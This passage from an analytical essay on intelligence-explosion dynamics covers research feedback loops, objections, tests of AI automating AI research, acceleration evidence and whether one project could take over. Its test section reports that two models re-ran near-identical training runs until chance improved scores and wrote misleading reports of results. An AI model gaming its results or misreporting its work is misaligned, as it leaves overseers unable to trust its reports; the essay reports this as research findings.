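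A one-time speedup can't move a system across the threshold, because r depends on how much harder ideas become to find as research accumulates, not on how fast it accumulates. This reasoning doesn't cover a continuing series of speedups. In Eth and Davidson's example, better software is used to run more copies, but a project could also use it to make each copy think faster.

When research is hard to divide, running copies faster helps more than running more of them. Suppose quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace of research, because many of them duplicate work or wait for one another's results. If software becomes 100 times as efficient, a project can do research ten times as fast by running 100 times as many copies, or 100 times as fast by running the same number of copies at 100 times the speed. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that 50 times as many staff are equivalent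 to only three times as much sequential work, which implies an even larger advantage for speed.

This choice can also move a system across the threshold. Estimates of r usually measure effort by the number of researchers, so they already include the diminishing returns from adding people. If quadrupling the staff only doubles the pace, a measured r of 0.8 corresponds to 1.6 for a project that turns all its gains into speed. Faster copies could therefore produce an intelligence explosion in a research field where more copies would not.

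In practice, a project can turn only part of its gains into speed, because a language model has to do many calculations in sequence for each token. Faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

### Three feedback loops

AI could improve more than just software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chips. The authors call their numbers very rough.

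| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | research at chip designers and manufacturers | changing factories and making new chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | building and running chip factories | building factories (years) | 80% | 10^5 |

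Each chance is for one loop by itself and excludes human obstacles such as regulation. Davidson and colleagues put the chance at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three.

In the research model, the r values for software and chip design add together if AI systems divide their work between the two and the amount of research they can do depends on software multiplied by hardware. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, each feedback loop would fizzle alone, but together they have an r of 1.2 and would keep going. Historically, r has been about 5 for chips, although that figure counts spending on equipment as well as thinking.

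The delays make an explosion less sudden. Eth and Davidson reply that training could become faster too. For instance, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for training a larger model. If the first run takes three months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into 30 months.

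They add that progress could become extremely fast as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, but each run has to be shorter by a large enough fraction. If each run takes three months divided by its number in the sequence (3 months, 1.5 months, 1 month, 0.75 months and so on), the runs keep getting shorter but their total length has no limit.

The delays in the chip loops are harder to shorten because factories and machines operate in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues' observation that economies run in real time applies most directly here. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider a "bumpy" scenario plausible, in which software improves about a thousandfold and then progress slows until the chip loops take over. In another scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to speed up progress, which starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 but eventually becomes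 very fast as robots build more factories.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such growth assumptions are far too strong. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improvement would accelerate for long enough to make AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and Thorstad finds little.

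One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The best reply is that the research model already includes this effect. An 18-fold increase over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5, so ideas can get much harder to find without stopping an explosion.

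Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs' computing power grew exponentially, but their ratings rose by a roughly constant number of points a year. This is partly because the rating scale is logarithmic in the odds of winning. The software loop also doesn't require any single AI system to become smarter, because it can run on more copies, or faster ones, of a system as good as a top researcher.

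Even if this reply is right, a million fast copies of a good researcher might produce an explosion of discoveries without an explosion of intelligence in Thorstad's sense. Luuk's experiments and the number-guessing game suggest that faster thinking of the same kind is not always a substitute for better judgement.

Bottlenecks and physical limits are harder objections to answer. Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, but they see no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person uses about 10^24 operations to learn, while the first AI system to match top experts might need 10^29. That would leave room for a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency before AI even matched human learning.

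But progress could slow down long before it reaches the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling of software. The time per doubling falls from one month for the first to 0.74 months for the fifth, then starts rising after the sixth. A thousandfold gain takes 8.6 months, compared with 6.3 if r stays at 1.2 and 10 if it stays at 1. So if r is above 1 only briefly and by a small margin, progress speeds up much less than the word "explosion" suggests.

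Thorstad is right that the evidence doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen, but r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, so the evidence doesn't justify confidence that one won't happen either.

### Can AI do the research yet?

The software loop assumes that AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this assumption by Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

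By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading reports of their results, so people had to check everything they did.

Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had apparently memorized it from their training data. Ideas are therefore not the only bottleneck, because the models had trouble carrying this one out.

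*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar results from two case studies. In each, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected their results.

These tests are evidence against full automation in 2026, but they cover only three research problems. They also provide little evidence about how much AI speeds up research that people direct.

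### Is progress already speeding up?

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses interviews and internal data to study this second question inside one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. With models from all developers included, the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times.

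Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Still, a twofold speedup doesn't rule out a fizzle. By Amdahl's law, AI could never speed up the work more than twofold if people kept doing half of the original work at the old pace.

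Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the timing depends heavily on how the acceleration compounds. If the pace doubles each time AI makes as much progress as it did in the past year, the next such step takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many steps fit into one year. If each step raises the pace by only 20%, they take five years. If the gains in pace shrink from step to step, the total time may be infinite. We can't tell from a single observed speedup which of these cases applies.

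Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, apparently because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

### What the loss data add

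Another measure of progress is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The better the model predicts text it hasn't seen, the lower its loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures for the first time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

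The drop could have come from AI-driven research or from OpenAI clearing a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and previously unused computing power all at once. If so, the drop should slow when the backlog is gone, whereas a feedback loop from AI-driven research could keep it going.

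Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss OpenAI measured on a small amount of text hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet the models improved greatly in that time. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

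The capability indexes also don't show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that AI research, or AI's usefulness for research, is improving seven times as fast.

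Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders usually assumed. This supports the idea that software can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, so this evidence doesn't show that software would keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing.

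None of this evidence measures r directly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which amounts to 2.6 doublings of software efficiency. The value of r would be 2.6 if accumulated research effort doubled over the same year, but only 1, the threshold, if it grew sixfold. To choose between these, we would need to know how much research AI systems now do in addition to people.

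### Does an explosion produce a single winner?

Accelerating progress and takeover by one agent are separate outcomes. An agent with a constant growth advantage can take over without any acceleration, and several projects can accelerate together.

Suppose two projects have the same hardware, keep their software secret and develop it in the same way, but one started later. The table shows the ratio of the leader's software capability to the follower's when the leader's has improved a thousandfold. The leader's share of their combined capability is in brackets. As before, the first doubling takes one month.

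| r | Follower one month behind | Follower three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.04 times (51%) | 1.1 times (53%) |
| 1 | 2 times (67%) | 8 times (89%) |
| 1.2 | 6 times (86%) | 72 times (99%) |
| 2 | 108 times (99%) | 850 times (99.9%) |

At r = 1.2, progress accelerates in both columns, but the leader passes a 90% share only if its rival is three months behind. An explosion can greatly enlarge a small head start, but the result depends on how long that head start is and how soon the rival learns what the leader knows.

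Companies take such leaks seriously. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's loss figures because they help competitors see where the company stands. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that if developers agree to limit their models but keep improving their algorithms in private, rivals could steal those algorithms and catch up.

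A lead in software may also be short-lived. If the leader reaches the limit of what its chips can do, a rival three months behind reaches it three months later. To stay ahead, the leader has to use those three months to gain something its rival can't soon match, such as control of the chip supply. The leader would depend on slower partners for most such gains, and they could demand a share.

The kind of intelligence explosion also affects who gains power. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion based on software alone to concentrate power among the owners of the leading algorithms and chips, most likely in the United States. If progress also required better chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have a large share of the power. An explosion that required new factories and robots would spread power across a much wider industrial base and might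 heavily involve China and the Gulf states. By their estimates, the kind that requires new factories and robots is the most likely to accelerate.
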